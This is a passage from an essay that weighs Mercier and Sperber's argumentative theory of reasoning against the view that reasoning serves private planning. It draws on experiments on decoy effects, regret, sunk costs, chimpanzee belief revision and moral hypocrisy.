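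Another of Hsee's experiments is harder to see as a failure of reasoning. People saw a like-new music dictionary with 10,000 entries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, or both. Among those who saw only one, the smaller dictionary got higher ratings, but those who chose between the two preferred the larger one. Mercier and Sperber say that hardly anyone knows how many entries a music dictionary should have, so people rely on whatever is easy to cite, which is the cover when they see one book and the number of entries when they see both. Even if they are right, the torn dictionary is probably the better buy for someone who wants to look up composers, in which case comparing the two gave people a better reason and led them to a better choice.

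### Three beers

The best-known example comes from Itamar Simonson's 1989 experiments. Beer A was cheaper than beer B but not as good, and people chose each about equally often when those were the only two options. Simonson then added beer C, which cost more than B and was no better. More people then chose B, even though adding an option that hardly anyone should want should not affect the choice between A and B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect or the decoy effect, with B as the target and A as the competitor.

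Mercier and Sperber think a decoy works by giving people a reason for their choice. A person who can't decide between A and B can at least say that B is clearly better than C, the decoy. Simonson found that the effect was stronger when people had to justify themselves, and that people who chose for such reasons departed further from preferences they had stated beforehand.

The effect replicates well in the laboratory. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested 2,293 Americans with a design that the journal had accepted before they collected any data. About 2,000 of them chose between three versions of products such as laptops, shoes and paper towels. Among those who did not pick the decoy, 60 per cent chose the target and 40 per cent the competitor. The effect was statistically clear in 23 of the 24 ways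 of displaying the options. It was strongest when the decoy came first and the target stood next to it, with the target's share rising to 66 per cent. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, also concludes that decoys reliably change how popular one option is relative to another.

It is less clear that this happens much in shops. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, point out that people buying a television judge picture quality by looking at the screens, not by comparing two numbers. Frederick and his colleagues knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less artificial options, and could not replicate any of them. In one of their own tests, people chose between pictures of apples and oranges, and adding a mouldy apple did not make the good apples more popular.

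Mercier and Sperber predicted that other animals would not make such mistakes, but Hasan and colleagues list reports of the attraction effect in honeybees, hummingbirds, frogs, cats, monkeys and slime moulds. Researchers have also found the effect when people judge which of several rectangles has the largest area, where a decoy rectangle would hardly help them justify their answer. At least part of the effect must therefore have a cause other than the need to justify a choice. Perhaps people and animals compare similar options more often, and the target wins all of its comparisons with the decoy.

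Mercier and Sperber could say that people choosing beer have both this tendency and a need for reasons. In that case, reducing people's capacity for reasoning should weaken the attraction effect. Some experiments have instead found a larger effect among people who had just worn themselves out on a task requiring self-control, although psychologists have had trouble replicating that kind of exhaustion. The attraction effect is a robust finding, but it is weaker evidence for reason-based choice than it seemed in 2011.

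### When the wrong choice costs money

Most of these experiments used options that were about equally good. A person who can't decide between two equally good beers is no worse off if adding a third, the decoy, affects which one they pick. To find out whether decoys make people worse off, researchers need options that differ in value.

Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, asked people in Grenoble to buy three litres of petrol from one of several offers and let them keep what they did not spend. The offers came in different quantities at different prices, so finding the cheapest took some estimating. The decoy offer had the same quantity as the target offer but a higher price, which made the target look good at a glance. Participants had 20 seconds and could change their minds as often as they liked. The computer then picked one of the 20 seconds at random and paid them according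 to the offer they had selected at that moment. This gave them a reason to choose quickly and to correct a bad choice as soon as they noticed it.

On average, people first clicked after about five seconds, and the target soon had a lead of about 25 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for differences in price. By the end, the lead had shrunk to nearly zero in the first experiment (111 participants) and to about a third of its peak in the second (198 participants). Some of the decline came from slower and more careful people making their first choice late, but in the first experiment most of it came from people revising their answers. The effect remained large only when the target and the competitor cost the same.

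These people were alone, with nobody to convince, and a few more seconds of thought made them better off, as someone who holds the planner view would expect. But finding the cheapest petrol is arithmetic, which a person can check without help. Someone choosing a beer can't calculate a price per unit of pleasure, so they have no comparable way to check their choice. Other researchers have found that the attraction effect grows as people get more time, at least over the first few seconds, and one team found it weaker in relatively fast decisions than in slow ones. So more thought does not remove the effect in every setting.

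### Answering to oneself

Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, asked whether it matters whom a person expects to answer to. Students imagined choosing between three jobs, one of which was a decoy meant to make another, the target, look better. Some first read a reminder that the job they picked might not suit them and that they might wish they had picked another. Of the 23 students who did not read the reminder, 87 per cent chose the target, compared with 62 per cent of the 39 who did.

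A larger experiment with 242 students added a condition in which students learned that they would have to write an essay explaining how they had decided, that a graduate student would evaluate it, and that the researchers might interview them. Some students chose a job for themselves and others chose a plant manager for a company. The decoy favoured one option for half the students and the other option for the rest, so if it had no influence, about 50 per cent of students should choose the target, the option it favoured.

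| Before choosing, students | Chose the target |
|---|---|
| Read nothing extra | 68% |
| Read the reminder about regret | 41% |
| Expected to explain themselves to others | 76% |

The reminder removed the attraction effect. The 27-percentage-point difference from the students who read nothing extra is large and unlikely to be chance. The rise from 68 to 76 per cent among students who expected an audience could easily be chance, and it came entirely from those hiring a manager. Expecting an audience made no difference to those choosing a job for themselves (71 per cent without it and 70 per cent with it). *Intuitive Politicians or Unintuitive Penitents*, another version of the same paper, nevertheless reports that accountability to others made the effect worse, and Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb repeated this in a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's article. Simonson found an increase in 1989,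 so the claim may be true, but these experiments add little support for it. They show that having to answer to others did not make people choose more carefully.

Connolly and colleagues think people hold a reason to a higher standard when they have to satisfy themselves. Being better than the decoy may be enough to justify a job to a stranger, but it is no comfort to someone stuck in that job and bored by it. The students who had read about regret said they had worried more about justifying the choice to themselves, and students who worried about this chose the target less often. However, the students gave these answers after choosing, and may have been making sense of what they had already done. The fall to 41 per cent shows that an irrelevant option had stopped influencing the students, but not that any of them chose a better job.

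Connolly and Reb report in *Regret Aversion and Reason-Based Choice* that thinking about regret affects some reason-based choices but not others. In their commentary, they explain that it weakened people's preference for the middle option, but made no difference when people broke a tie by picking the option that was better on the feature they cared about most. People can still accept that reason for choosing after thinking about it, so there was no mistake to correct.

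Connolly and Reb don't take these results as support for the planner view. They find Mercier and Sperber's account of reasoning persuasive, and suggest that the fear of regret, an emotion, evolved separately and turns fluent arguers into good decision-makers. Mercier and Sperber might add that a person who asks "could I defend this to myself?" is still defending a choice, but to a better-informed critic. The experiments can't settle which interpretation is right, but they do show that people thinking about their own future can judge reasons strictly with no one else there.

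### Explaining a preference

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with experts than students who simply rated them. But disagreeing with an expert may not be a mistake when students are judging which jam they would like to eat themselves.

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) uses a better standard, how satisfied people are with their choice later. People evaluated two kinds of poster and took one home. Those who had first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different kind from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words and sound plausible. The features that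 make someone enjoy a poster for weeks may be hard to describe.

The poster result is close to what Mercier and Sperber expect, and the harm fell on the people who made the choice. Mercier and Sperber also cite experiments in which people who gave reasons became worse at predicting basketball results, and in which the attitudes they stated after giving reasons were poor guides to what they later did. The general finding therefore doesn't rest on one experiment, though there seems to be no direct replication of the poster study. The instruction also matters, because participants had to work out why they felt as they did, while a planner needs to work out what would happen under each option. Someone could be bad at explaining their taste in posters and still be good at deciding whether they can afford a flat.

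Ap Dijksterhuis argued that people make difficult choices best when they stop thinking about them. In his experiments, participants saw a rapid series of facts about four cars or flats, one of which had the most good features. Some then thought about their choice for a few minutes, while others did an unrelated task, such as a word puzzle. In several experiments, those who did the unrelated task chose the best option more often. A meta-analysis by researchers who support the theory estimated the average advantage at about 0.22 standard deviations, which is small.

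This finding has not held up well. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, reproduced the conditions in which that meta-analysis had found the largest advantages and tested 399 students, each of whom made one choice after deliberating and another after doing a puzzle. They found no evidence that the puzzle helped. In their own meta-analysis, only studies with small samples had found an advantage. Mercier and Sperber already knew of failed replications by 2011, but the lesson they drew from the research was that, on average, a few minutes of deliberation had not produced better choices than deciding at once.

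This finding counts against the planner view, though perhaps only slightly. The participants could no longer see the facts about each car when they deliberated, so they had to rely on what they remembered from 48 brief displays. Outside the laboratory, a person making a difficult choice can write things down, look up what they have forgotten and return to the decision the next day.

### Money already spent

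Suppose someone has spent £900 on a training course, and finishing it would cost another £300 but be worth only £200 to them. They should stop, because the £900 is gone either way and finishing would lose them another £100. Many people carry on in such cases to avoid wasting what they have spent, which psychologists call the sunk-cost fallacy. The usual example is Concorde, which the British and French governments kept paying for after they knew it would never make a profit.

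Studies in the 1980s repeatedly documented the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already spent. Mercier and Sperber call the fallacy robust in humans and attribute it to explicit reasons such as "do not waste". Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that animals don't commit it and that young children seem less prone to it than adults, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning prevented it. Experiments that changed only the available justifications also suggest that reasons contribute to the fallacy. People were less likely to keep investing when they could justify the waste, and more likely to when abandoning the project was harder to justify.

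The experiments on excuses are better evidence than the comparison with animals, because a person who cared only about the money would ignore a change in how good the decision sounds. Pigeons do make the mistake of carrying on when they get no signal that it has become a bad bet, and it is hard to match an animal's situation to that of a person reading instructions.

However, people who have learned in class to ignore sunk costs can justify their choice by that rule, and then they choose well. Mercier and Sperber say that their theory and the older one agree on this case. These people also decide better for themselves by attending to a reason, even though someone else had to supply it.

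### Noticing a conflict with logic

Mercier and Sperber describe the people who solve abstract puzzles alone as exceptions who have learned to control a bias in favour of their own ideas. The psychologist Wim De Neys disagrees in *The freak in all of us* (2011), a commentary on their article. He thinks researchers who count only right and wrong answers miss much of what lone reasoners do.

Many people accept arguments such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since horses also need water and are not flowers. Yet De Neys reports that people spend longer solving and looking at problems in which belief and logic conflict, and remember them better afterwards. Brain areas that respond to conflict are active even when people give the wrong answer. After such problems, people are also slower to recognise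 words connected with the believable answer, which suggests that they had tried to suppress it. A small effect of this kind appeared even in people who always went with their beliefs. De Neys concludes that nearly everybody tries to follow logic, and that those who succeed are better at holding back the tempting answer.

This counts against the idea that people reasoning alone only collect support for their first thought. It supports the planner view less than it might seem to, because most of these people still got the answer wrong, and a vague sense that something is off doesn't help anyone choose a pension. If people hesitate over the roses problem without being aware of any reason to, they also aren't reasoning in Mercier and Sperber's sense.

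### Planning ahead

Nearly all these experiments ask people to pick one of a few options, whereas Rolls's planner has to give up a reward now for a better one later. Reasoning could help with that kind of planning even if it leads people to choose posters badly.

Planning could help even someone who has no audience. Suppose a woman counts anything she can have today at double its value. She can receive £100 on the first of next month or £130 a week later. Today both sums are in the future, so she prefers the £130. On the first, the £100 feels like £200, so she takes it. If she foresees this and arranges today to receive only the later payment, she ends up £30 better off. Economists call this precommitment.

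Some evidence suggests that slowing down helps with such choices. Gaudeul and Crosetto mention experiments in which researchers made people wait before choosing. The delay led to less impatient decisions, both in the laboratory and in everyday life, and in other work it led to healthier food choices. But the researchers imposed the delay, so these results don't show that people would have slowed down on their own. The wait may also have let a craving fade without any reasoning.

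Imagining how things might turn out can also help, depending on what people imagine. Connolly and colleagues describe experiments in which people who thought about regret searched for more information before deciding, and learned more from a repeated task because they were willing to see what they would have got from the options they had turned down. People did well when Reb and Connolly led them to think about blaming themselves for a bad decision. Those who thought only about a disappointing result avoided the painful comparison with the options they had turned down, learned more slowly and did worse in the end.

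Even if people who deliberate more live healthier or richer lives, deliberation may not be the reason. They may also differ from others in education, income and intelligence, any of which could explain the result. Mercier and Sperber would expect a modest link between deliberation and better lives anyway, since they think reasoning usually leads to good decisions.

Precommitment is a better test, because it requires people to do something that is hard to justify, while "keep your options open" is among the easiest reasons to give. Mercier and Sperber cite research by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert in which people were reluctant to make an irreversible decision, even when they would have been better off making it. The woman in the example has to give up an option for good, and she may find it awkward to explain why she can't trust herself to wait. If people who think harder about such choices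 bind themselves more often, and are better off for it, reasoning would be leading them away from the easy justification. If thinking harder makes them keep the option open and take the £100, that would count against the planner view on the kind of decision that suits it best.

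## Could an ability that evolved for arguing also serve private planning?

People might plan well with an ability that evolved for arguing, because a trait can begin with one use and later acquire another. Several of Mercier and Sperber's critics raised this possibility in 2011, and some accepted that reasoning may well have begun as argument.

### Feathers, bone and a heron's wings

The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, pointed out that biologists used "adaptation" both for a feature that natural selection built for its present role and for any feature that now helps an organism survive and reproduce. They proposed "exaptation" for a feature that is useful now but evolved for something else, or for nothing in particular. Their earliest example comes from Darwin. The skull bones of newborn mammals have not yet fused, which makes birth easier. But young birds and reptiles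 also have unfused skulls, and they only have to break out of an egg. Darwin concluded that the gaps between the bones came from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later benefited from them.

Feathers may have evolved to keep small dinosaurs warm, and only later helped their descendants fly. Natural selection then improved them for flying. Gould and Vrba call such improvements secondary adaptations, and think biologists can in principle tell them apart from the original feature. For example, the black heron of Africa spreads its wings over shallow water like an umbrella, and the shade helps it see fish. The posture seems to have a genetic basis, so it is an adaptation for fishing, but the wings look no different from those of close relatives that don't fish this way.

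Natural selection may have altered reasoning for private planning, or people may simply plan with an ability that evolved for arguing. In the second case, planning could still be very useful. Gould and Vrba thought that most of what the human brain now does to help people survive is exaptation.

It is easy to claim that a trait later acquired a new use, so that claim needs evidence too. Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews (2002) argue in *Adaptationism, exaptationism, and evolutionary behavioral science* that researchers must test and reject explanations of a feature as an adaptation before explaining it as an exaptation. An exaptation must also increase reproductive success, so planning could be one only if plans on the whole led to more descendants.

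### Foresight

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people often use reasoning to justify what intuition has already suggested, as he and Wason proposed for the selection task in 1975. But he argues that even if reasoning evolved for arguing, it was later co-opted for reflective thinking and for choosing by consequences. He also cites a finding that people may hold back from an intuitive choice when they can't justify it. Looking for justifications can therefore prevent a mistake even when nobody is there to object.

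Mercier and Sperber say that coping with novelty and anticipating the future describes learning in general. Evans answers that learning only lets an animal repeat what has worked before, which is little help with a problem that nobody has faced. Since 1945, politicians have refrained from using nuclear weapons against their enemies, presumably because they could foresee the result. Governments also base much climate policy on detailed thinking about the planet's future, with the help of computer models. Evans thinks the mind capable of such foresight was an evolutionary accident. Language, large forebrains and the ability to think about thoughts made it possible, but none of them evolved because animals needed such a mind, or other species would have evolved one too.

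Mercier and Sperber reply that people do anticipate the future, but may do so by imagination and simulation. A general can picture the aftermath of a nuclear strike without considering whether one claim supports another. They also ask which features of reasoning are tailored to foresight. Evans does not name any, but he points out that people who solve novel problems well also tend to have higher general intelligence and more working memory. Mercier and Sperber answer that the separate mechanisms they propose for reasoning, planning and imagination may share resources such as working memory, so people with more of it would do better at all three.

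Foresight of this kind seems to need reasoning as well as imagination, though. A minister who pictures a flooded city still has to treat the picture as a reason to close a power station, and weigh it against the price of electricity. Evans's examples are also a poor guide to what people do in private, because nuclear and climate policy are developed in cabinets, parliaments and scientific journals, where people argue at length. The examples fit Mercier and Sperber's theory at least as well as his.

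### Arguing with a future self

In *Reasoning, argumentation, and cognition*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2011) gives another reason to think that reasoning began in public. To build an argument, a person needs some grasp of what follows from what. For example, "if it rained, the road is wet" and "it rained" imply "the road is wet". People could learn such rules as patterns of words by arguing with their peers, whereas they would have to be taught abstract rules. Silent reasoning would then be argument in inner speech.

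Frankish thinks people have since come to use this inner argument privately, to defend their decisions against their future selves. Suppose a woman can have £100 on the first of the month or £130 a week later, and expects to give in and take the £100. If she can't bind herself in advance, she can work out today why waiting is worth it and hope the reasons still convince her on the day. One-sided reasons suit her purpose, because a balanced list would help her talk herself out of waiting.

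Sticking to a decision can be worthwhile even when it wasn't quite the best one. Someone ten months into learning Spanish may hear that Italian would have been slightly more useful at work. If they switched whenever a new consideration favored the other language, they might never learn either. Frankish suggests that people therefore settle on decisions they find easy to justify to themselves and then look for reasons to support them. This would explain both myside bias and reason-based choice in people who expect no audience.

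Mercier and Sperber agree that reasoning can strengthen resolve. But they argue that if weak resolve had been a serious enough problem, natural selection would presumably have strengthened resolve directly instead of adapting reasoning to find supporting arguments. They add that using reasons to bolster beliefs and decisions probably does more harm than good.

Their point about resolve is weak, because natural selection works with existing traits. Gould and Vrba discuss the idea that bone began as a store of phosphate and came to support the body much later, though no engineer would design a skeleton by starting with a mineral store. Frankish's proposal also needs no new adaptation, because on Mercier and Sperber's own theory people already searched for one-sided reasons. The point about harm is stronger, since someone who finishes a worthless course because they have paid for it is also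 defending an earlier decision. Whether the habit helps overall depends on how good people's first decisions are and how much they lose by switching, and neither side measures this.

Researchers could test Frankish's idea by varying whether people can go back on a decision. If he is right, people should collect more reasons for a choice they expect to be tempted to reverse than for one they can't reverse, even when nobody will ask about it. The bolstering experiments that Mercier and Sperber rely on instead varied whether people expected to answer to others.

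### A conversation with nobody else

Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran take their alternative from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. On this view, people turn conversation inward. The result is structured like a dialogue, but its main use is to help them reach new conclusions. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran present this as an option worth considering but don't claim it is clearly better than Mercier and Sperber's, and they concede that confirmation bias fits the argumentative theory better.

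Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran think that Mercier and Sperber underrate what solitary reasoning can do for people. Mercier and Sperber discuss an experiment in which people could choose a larger chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a smaller, more attractive one, and they treat choosing the larger one as a mistake. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran reply that if our ancestors had faced a choice like this, those who reasoned would have done better.

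Mercier and Sperber accept that private reasoning may be a secondary function, but ask why it would have the structure of a dialogue. A computer scientist who set out to design a reasoning program, without argument in mind, would hardly choose that structure, and typical reasoning programs produce arguments without two sides taking turns. They conclude that the dialogue is a mark of what reasoning mainly evolved for. (AI models that learn to reason through training now offer another way to test the remark.)

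This is good evidence about where reasoning came from, but Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran agree that it came from dialogue. An inherited structure doesn't show which benefits preserved the ability afterwards.

In *Artificial cognitive systems*, another commentary on the 2011 paper, John Fox describes building software for medical decisions. His early programs used logic and probability, and he found it hard to extend them to the flexible thinking that people manage, partly because they kept no record of the grounds for a conclusion that could be questioned later. He and his colleagues then developed a system that stores each claim with its grounds and a measure of how far they support it, so that it can combine the arguments for and against each diagnosis or treatment. Fox concludes that keeping track of reasons helps an artificial agent whether it works alone or with others. His system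 weighs pros and cons without two sides taking turns, so it does not contradict Mercier and Sperber's remark about dialogue. But it does count against the idea that only someone with an audience has a use for reasons.

Solitary reasoning may also not be much of a dialogue. Most of the people Kuhn asked to think about school failure had not considered the other side. Their thinking resembled a speaker's preparation for one side of an argument, as Mercier and Sperber would expect. If people had internalized whole conversations, they should have thought of objections too. Kuhn's pupils learned to consider objections, but only after months of debating.

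### Which disagreements are about words

Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of "reasoning". Rolls includes multi-step planning, whereas Mercier and Sperber include only attending to reasons. They say that intuition guides the vast majority of actions and takes account of costs and benefits without producing reasons.

| What the person does | Reasoning for Rolls? | Reasoning for Mercier and Sperber? |
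|---|---|---|
| Reaches for food they want | No | No |
| Arrives at a plan of several steps without attending to reasons for it | Yes | No, this is inference |
| Arrives at the same plan and accepts it for reasons they are aware of | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts a diagnosis because they trust the doctor | No, since there is no plan | Yes |

Rolls and his opponents could therefore both be right, each about a different ability.

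Mercier and Sperber say that a critic must show that their definition fails to pick out something distinct enough to study, not just offer another definition. Rolls's account suggests how a critic might do this, because he holds that a person whose plan has failed must find the faulty step. Suppose the parent with four children, three schools and one car keeps arriving late at the second school. To fix the plan, the parent may ask why it had seemed workable, and realise that it assumed the first school opened its gates at a quarter past eight. The parent is then attending to reasons in Mercier and Sperber's sense while planning, with nobody to convince.

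If people usually repair plans like this, then planning and reasoning are not as separate as Mercier and Sperber suggest. But the parent might just leave ten minutes earlier, see what happens and never think about the assumption. How often people do each is an empirical question that we can't settle by choosing a definition.

### Chimpanzees and bad clues

Sterelny says that, on the standard view, people first reasoned privately and later together, and that Mercier and Sperber reverse this order. The standard order would look more likely if animals that don't argue could evaluate their own evidence. In 2011 Mercier and Sperber knew of no evidence that other animals reason, but there is now some to consider.

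Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, report that chimpanzees looking for hidden food changed their choice when a new clue was stronger than the old one and kept it when the new clue was weaker. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes four experiments of this kind. In one, 22 chimpanzees chose a location because they heard something rattle there or saw what looked like food through a blurry screen. In some trials, the experimenter then undermined that clue by revealing a stone that could have made the noise or a picture of an apple stuck to the screen. In others, the experimenter revealed something that left the clue intact, such as a leaf or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched to the other location significantly more often when the clue was undermined.

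According to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, finds this very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. There may be a simpler explanation. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, a box with food always rattles, and one box in five also contains a stone, which rattles too.

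- Box 1 rattles. The chance that it holds the food is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 per cent.
- The experimenter takes a stone out of box 1. The stone explains the noise whether or not there is food, so the chance falls back to 50 per cent.

Even a slight hint in favour of box 2 would now make it the better choice. An animal could reach this result by keeping track of what is in the boxes, without thinking of the rattle as a reason for its belief.

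*Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* distinguishes evidence about the world from higher-order evidence, which concerns whether one's evidence is any good. The stone can count as either. The picture of the apple is harder to treat as only evidence about the world, although an animal might take it, too, as a fact about what is behind the screen.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested something closer to Rolls's interest in planning. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups and could then swap its choice for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees accepted the swap more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. They also changed their choices appropriately after learning what was in the cup they had not picked. Jones and Call conclude that an animal doesn't need language to work out that food hidden in one of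 two places must be in the second if it isn't in the first. This inference is much simpler than a plan involving several people, so Rolls could still be right that such plans need syntax.

Chimpanzees may therefore have some of the abilities that arguing later built on, such as comparing the strength of evidence and noticing when it fails. In another of the four experiments, they also changed their minds more often when a competitor had evidence and they had none than when they had evidence and the competitor had none, though this result was only just statistically significant. None of the experiments shows a chimpanzee searching for reasons to support a conclusion it already holds, which is the ability that Mercier and Sperber think evolved for arguing. Hanna Schleihauf suggests that giving and asking for reasons is what makes humans special.

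### What reshaping would look like

Biologists could compare the heron's wings with those of its relatives. Researchers studying reasoning would have to find features that help a person thinking alone and that arguing would not have produced. One such feature would be a tendency to look harder for flaws in plans that affect only oneself than in opinions one expects to defend. The students who thought about regret did something like this when they stopped following the decoy, but they needed a reminder.

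Such a tendency would also have to appear in people without special training. Frankish notes that reasoning strategies respond to instruction and vary greatly between people, so a person could learn to plan well with an ability that natural selection never adapted for planning. Mercier and Sperber similarly note that people can use their mouths to play wind instruments. They say a new use becomes a biological function only if it contributes enough to reproductive success. Nobody in this debate has estimated how much private reasoning contributed.

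Studies of people with brain injuries might show whether arguing and planning share a mechanism. If some patients could judge arguments well but not fix a failed plan, and others could do the reverse, planning and reasoning would look like separate abilities, as Mercier and Sperber suggest. If patients who lost the ability to judge arguments also lost the ability to fix their plans, reasoning would look like part of planning.

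Many features of reasoning could have been selected for either arguing or planning. As Frankish says, sound arguments tend to convince people and good decisions tend to be defensible, so selection for planning would often have favoured the same skills as selection for arguing. The clearest exception is myside bias, which helps speakers but not solitary planners. If natural selection had done much to adapt reasoning to private use, the bias should fade when people reason alone, but in experiments so far it mostly doesn't. This suggests that natural selection has done little to adapt reasoning to private planning, unless Frankish is right that the bias protects good decisions from later temptation.

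## If reasoning evolved for arguing, whose interests does it serve?

If natural selection did little to adapt reasoning to private planning, it may seem that reasoning can't help people act for themselves against what their genes have made rewarding. The argument would go like this:

1. Reasoning mainly finds support for conclusions that intuition already favours.
2. Those intuitions largely reflect gene-specified rewards and what a person has learned while pursuing them.
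3. A process that mainly supports conclusions from another source can't overrule that source.
4. So reasoning is not an independent route by which a person can overrule the genes.

Mercier and Sperber's work provides the first step and Rolls's provides most of the second, but none of them draws the conclusion. Rolls rejects it because he holds that the brain's reasoning systems "can provide different goals for action" from those of its emotional systems.

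### Does reasoning only follow intuition?

*Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a study of 1,686 people, provides some evidence for the first step. People under cognitive load, who had less capacity for reasoning because they had to keep something else in mind, gave fewer reasons for their moral judgements. They were also more often "dumbfounded", meaning that they held on to a judgement they couldn't defend. The load did not change people's judgements, so the judgements don't seem to have depended on the reasons.

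Reasons matter more when people are torn. In an experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them a second, identical one. Most people who imagined winning the first gamble accepted the second, since they could afford to lose half their winnings. Most who imagined losing also accepted, to make up for the loss. But most of those who did not yet know the result declined, although they would apparently have accepted either way. Tversky and Shafir argue that the two reasons for accepting contradict each other, so people who didn't know the result had no single reason to give. When the researchers changed the gamble so that the same reason applied in both cases, people made the same choice whether or not they knew the result.

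The second gamble was worth 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50 on average, so people gave up something they seemed to want because they couldn't justify it. Mercier and Sperber also accept that someone who can't find good arguments for an opinion may retreat to a weaker position or come to like the opinion less, much as a lawyer with no defence may advise a client to settle. So the first step holds best for opinions that people already hold firmly, and many people are torn about questions such as whether to have children.

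The second step depends on how much "learning" includes. Rolls points out that the same touch on the arm can produce very different emotions depending on who is touching, and that a person's knowledge and reasoning can contribute to an emotion. He also suggests that grief may be especially strong in humans because they can plan ahead and understand what a loss will mean for years to come. Someone's feelings today may therefore partly come from what they worked out last year. The researcher deciding whether to have a child may feel sick at the thought of handing over her project. That feeling is an intuition, but she wouldn't have it if she hadn't planned the project for a decade.

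The third step is the weakest. People usually have several intuitions at once, and these can conflict, as when someone wants both the ice cream and a healthy heart. Finding support for one can be enough to defeat the other. On Mercier and Sperber's own account, a person's sense that an argument is good is also an intuition, and it can go against what the person wants.

But accepting an argument doesn't make anyone act on it. Mercier and Sperber say that reasoning provides a justification for an action "without directly triggering it", and a smoker can agree with every argument for quitting while lighting a cigarette. The planner view needs an account of how a plan controls behaviour, which is why Rolls proposes a contest between planning and emotion. The numbered argument supports the narrower conclusion that people who reason alone about something they already want will rarely talk themselves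 out of it.

### Excusing the easy task

In a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, people seem to have reasoned against their own sense of fairness. According to *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, a journalist's column about the study, each participant could choose an easy task (looking for hidden images in a photograph), choose a hard one (solving maths and logic problems), or let a computer assign the tasks at random. A stranger would get the other task. Of the 94 participants, 87 took the easy task. On a scale from 1 (extremely unfair) to 7 (extremely fair), they rated this choice 4.5 on average when they made it themselves and 3.1 when somebody else did.

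The researchers then had people memorise seven numbers before judging, and these people judged their own selfish choice as harshly as anyone else's. According to Northeastern University (2008), where both researchers worked, DeSteno concluded that people have a basic negative response to unfairness, including their own, and become hypocritical by deliberately justifying what they did. Mercier and Sperber cite the experiment as a case in which reasoning lets people get away with violating their own moral intuitions.

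The result is awkward for the claim that reasoning only supports what intuition favours, because here intuition condemned the choice and reasoning excused it. Someone could defend the claim by counting the wish to look fair as an intuition too, but if any wish counts, every conclusion a person reaches will be one that intuition favoured, and no evidence could refute the claim.

People had already taken the easy task, so reasoning didn't help them get it. It let them think well of themselves afterwards and perhaps made it easier to do the same again. Mercier and Sperber make a similar point about criminals who find excuses for one crime and then find the next one easier to commit. Such reasoning benefits the individual in the short term but has little in common with the long-term planning Rolls describes.

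Accounts of the experiment differ on who judged the other people's choices. Mercier and Sperber say the judges were the people affected by those choices, whereas the university and the column say the judges watched somebody else choose. This matters because people left with the maths problems have their own motive for calling the choice unfair.

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication, and similar experiments have produced mixed results:

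- Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, asked 150 students to judge misdeeds that were described as either their own or someone else's. Students who had to remember a trivial string, such as 3333333, were half a point more lenient towards themselves. Those who had to remember something like f594jn8 were almost equally strict with both. But the gap doubled among students who had just done a tiring test of attention. In a later study by the same team, memorising increased the gap when people were in a bad mood.
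- Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment*, report six preregistered studies with 1,680 people, meaning that they had fixed their plans before collecting the data. People reliably judged questionable actions as less wrong when they benefited from them. The researchers expected time pressure or a second task to strengthen this bias, because people would be less able to correct it, but found no consistent effect.
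- Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated an earlier experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno about group loyalty, which involved the same choice between tasks. According to Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, the 610 participants generally thought that members of another group had assigned the tasks as fairly as they had themselves. The original finding did not replicate.

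It is fairly clear that people judge actions more leniently when they benefit from them. Mercier and Sperber need the experiment to show that this leniency requires reasoning, which is much less clear.

### Genes, speakers, listeners and groups

Arguing can benefit several parties, but not always all of them at once. Suppose a woman persuades her neighbours to dig the village well beside her house. She gains a shorter walk. Her neighbours, the audience, gain if she was right about where the water is and lose a week's digging if she was wrong. The village as a group gains if it gets a well sooner than it would have without the discussion. Her genes benefit only if the well leads to more surviving descendants for her or her relatives, which it may not if she is 70 and has no family.

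Mercier and Sperber say that reasoning fulfils its social function "by serving the social interests of individuals", not the collective interests of the group. Their theory therefore conflicts with the idea that reasoning evolved for private planning, but not with the idea that it benefits the person who reasons. The woman with the well, for example, argued in pursuit of her own interests.

We cannot infer whose interests a particular decision serves from the function of reasoning. Any ability that natural selection has favoured, whether planning or arguing, spread because it helped genes. But an ability can help genes on average even though some people use it in ways that hinder the spread of their own.

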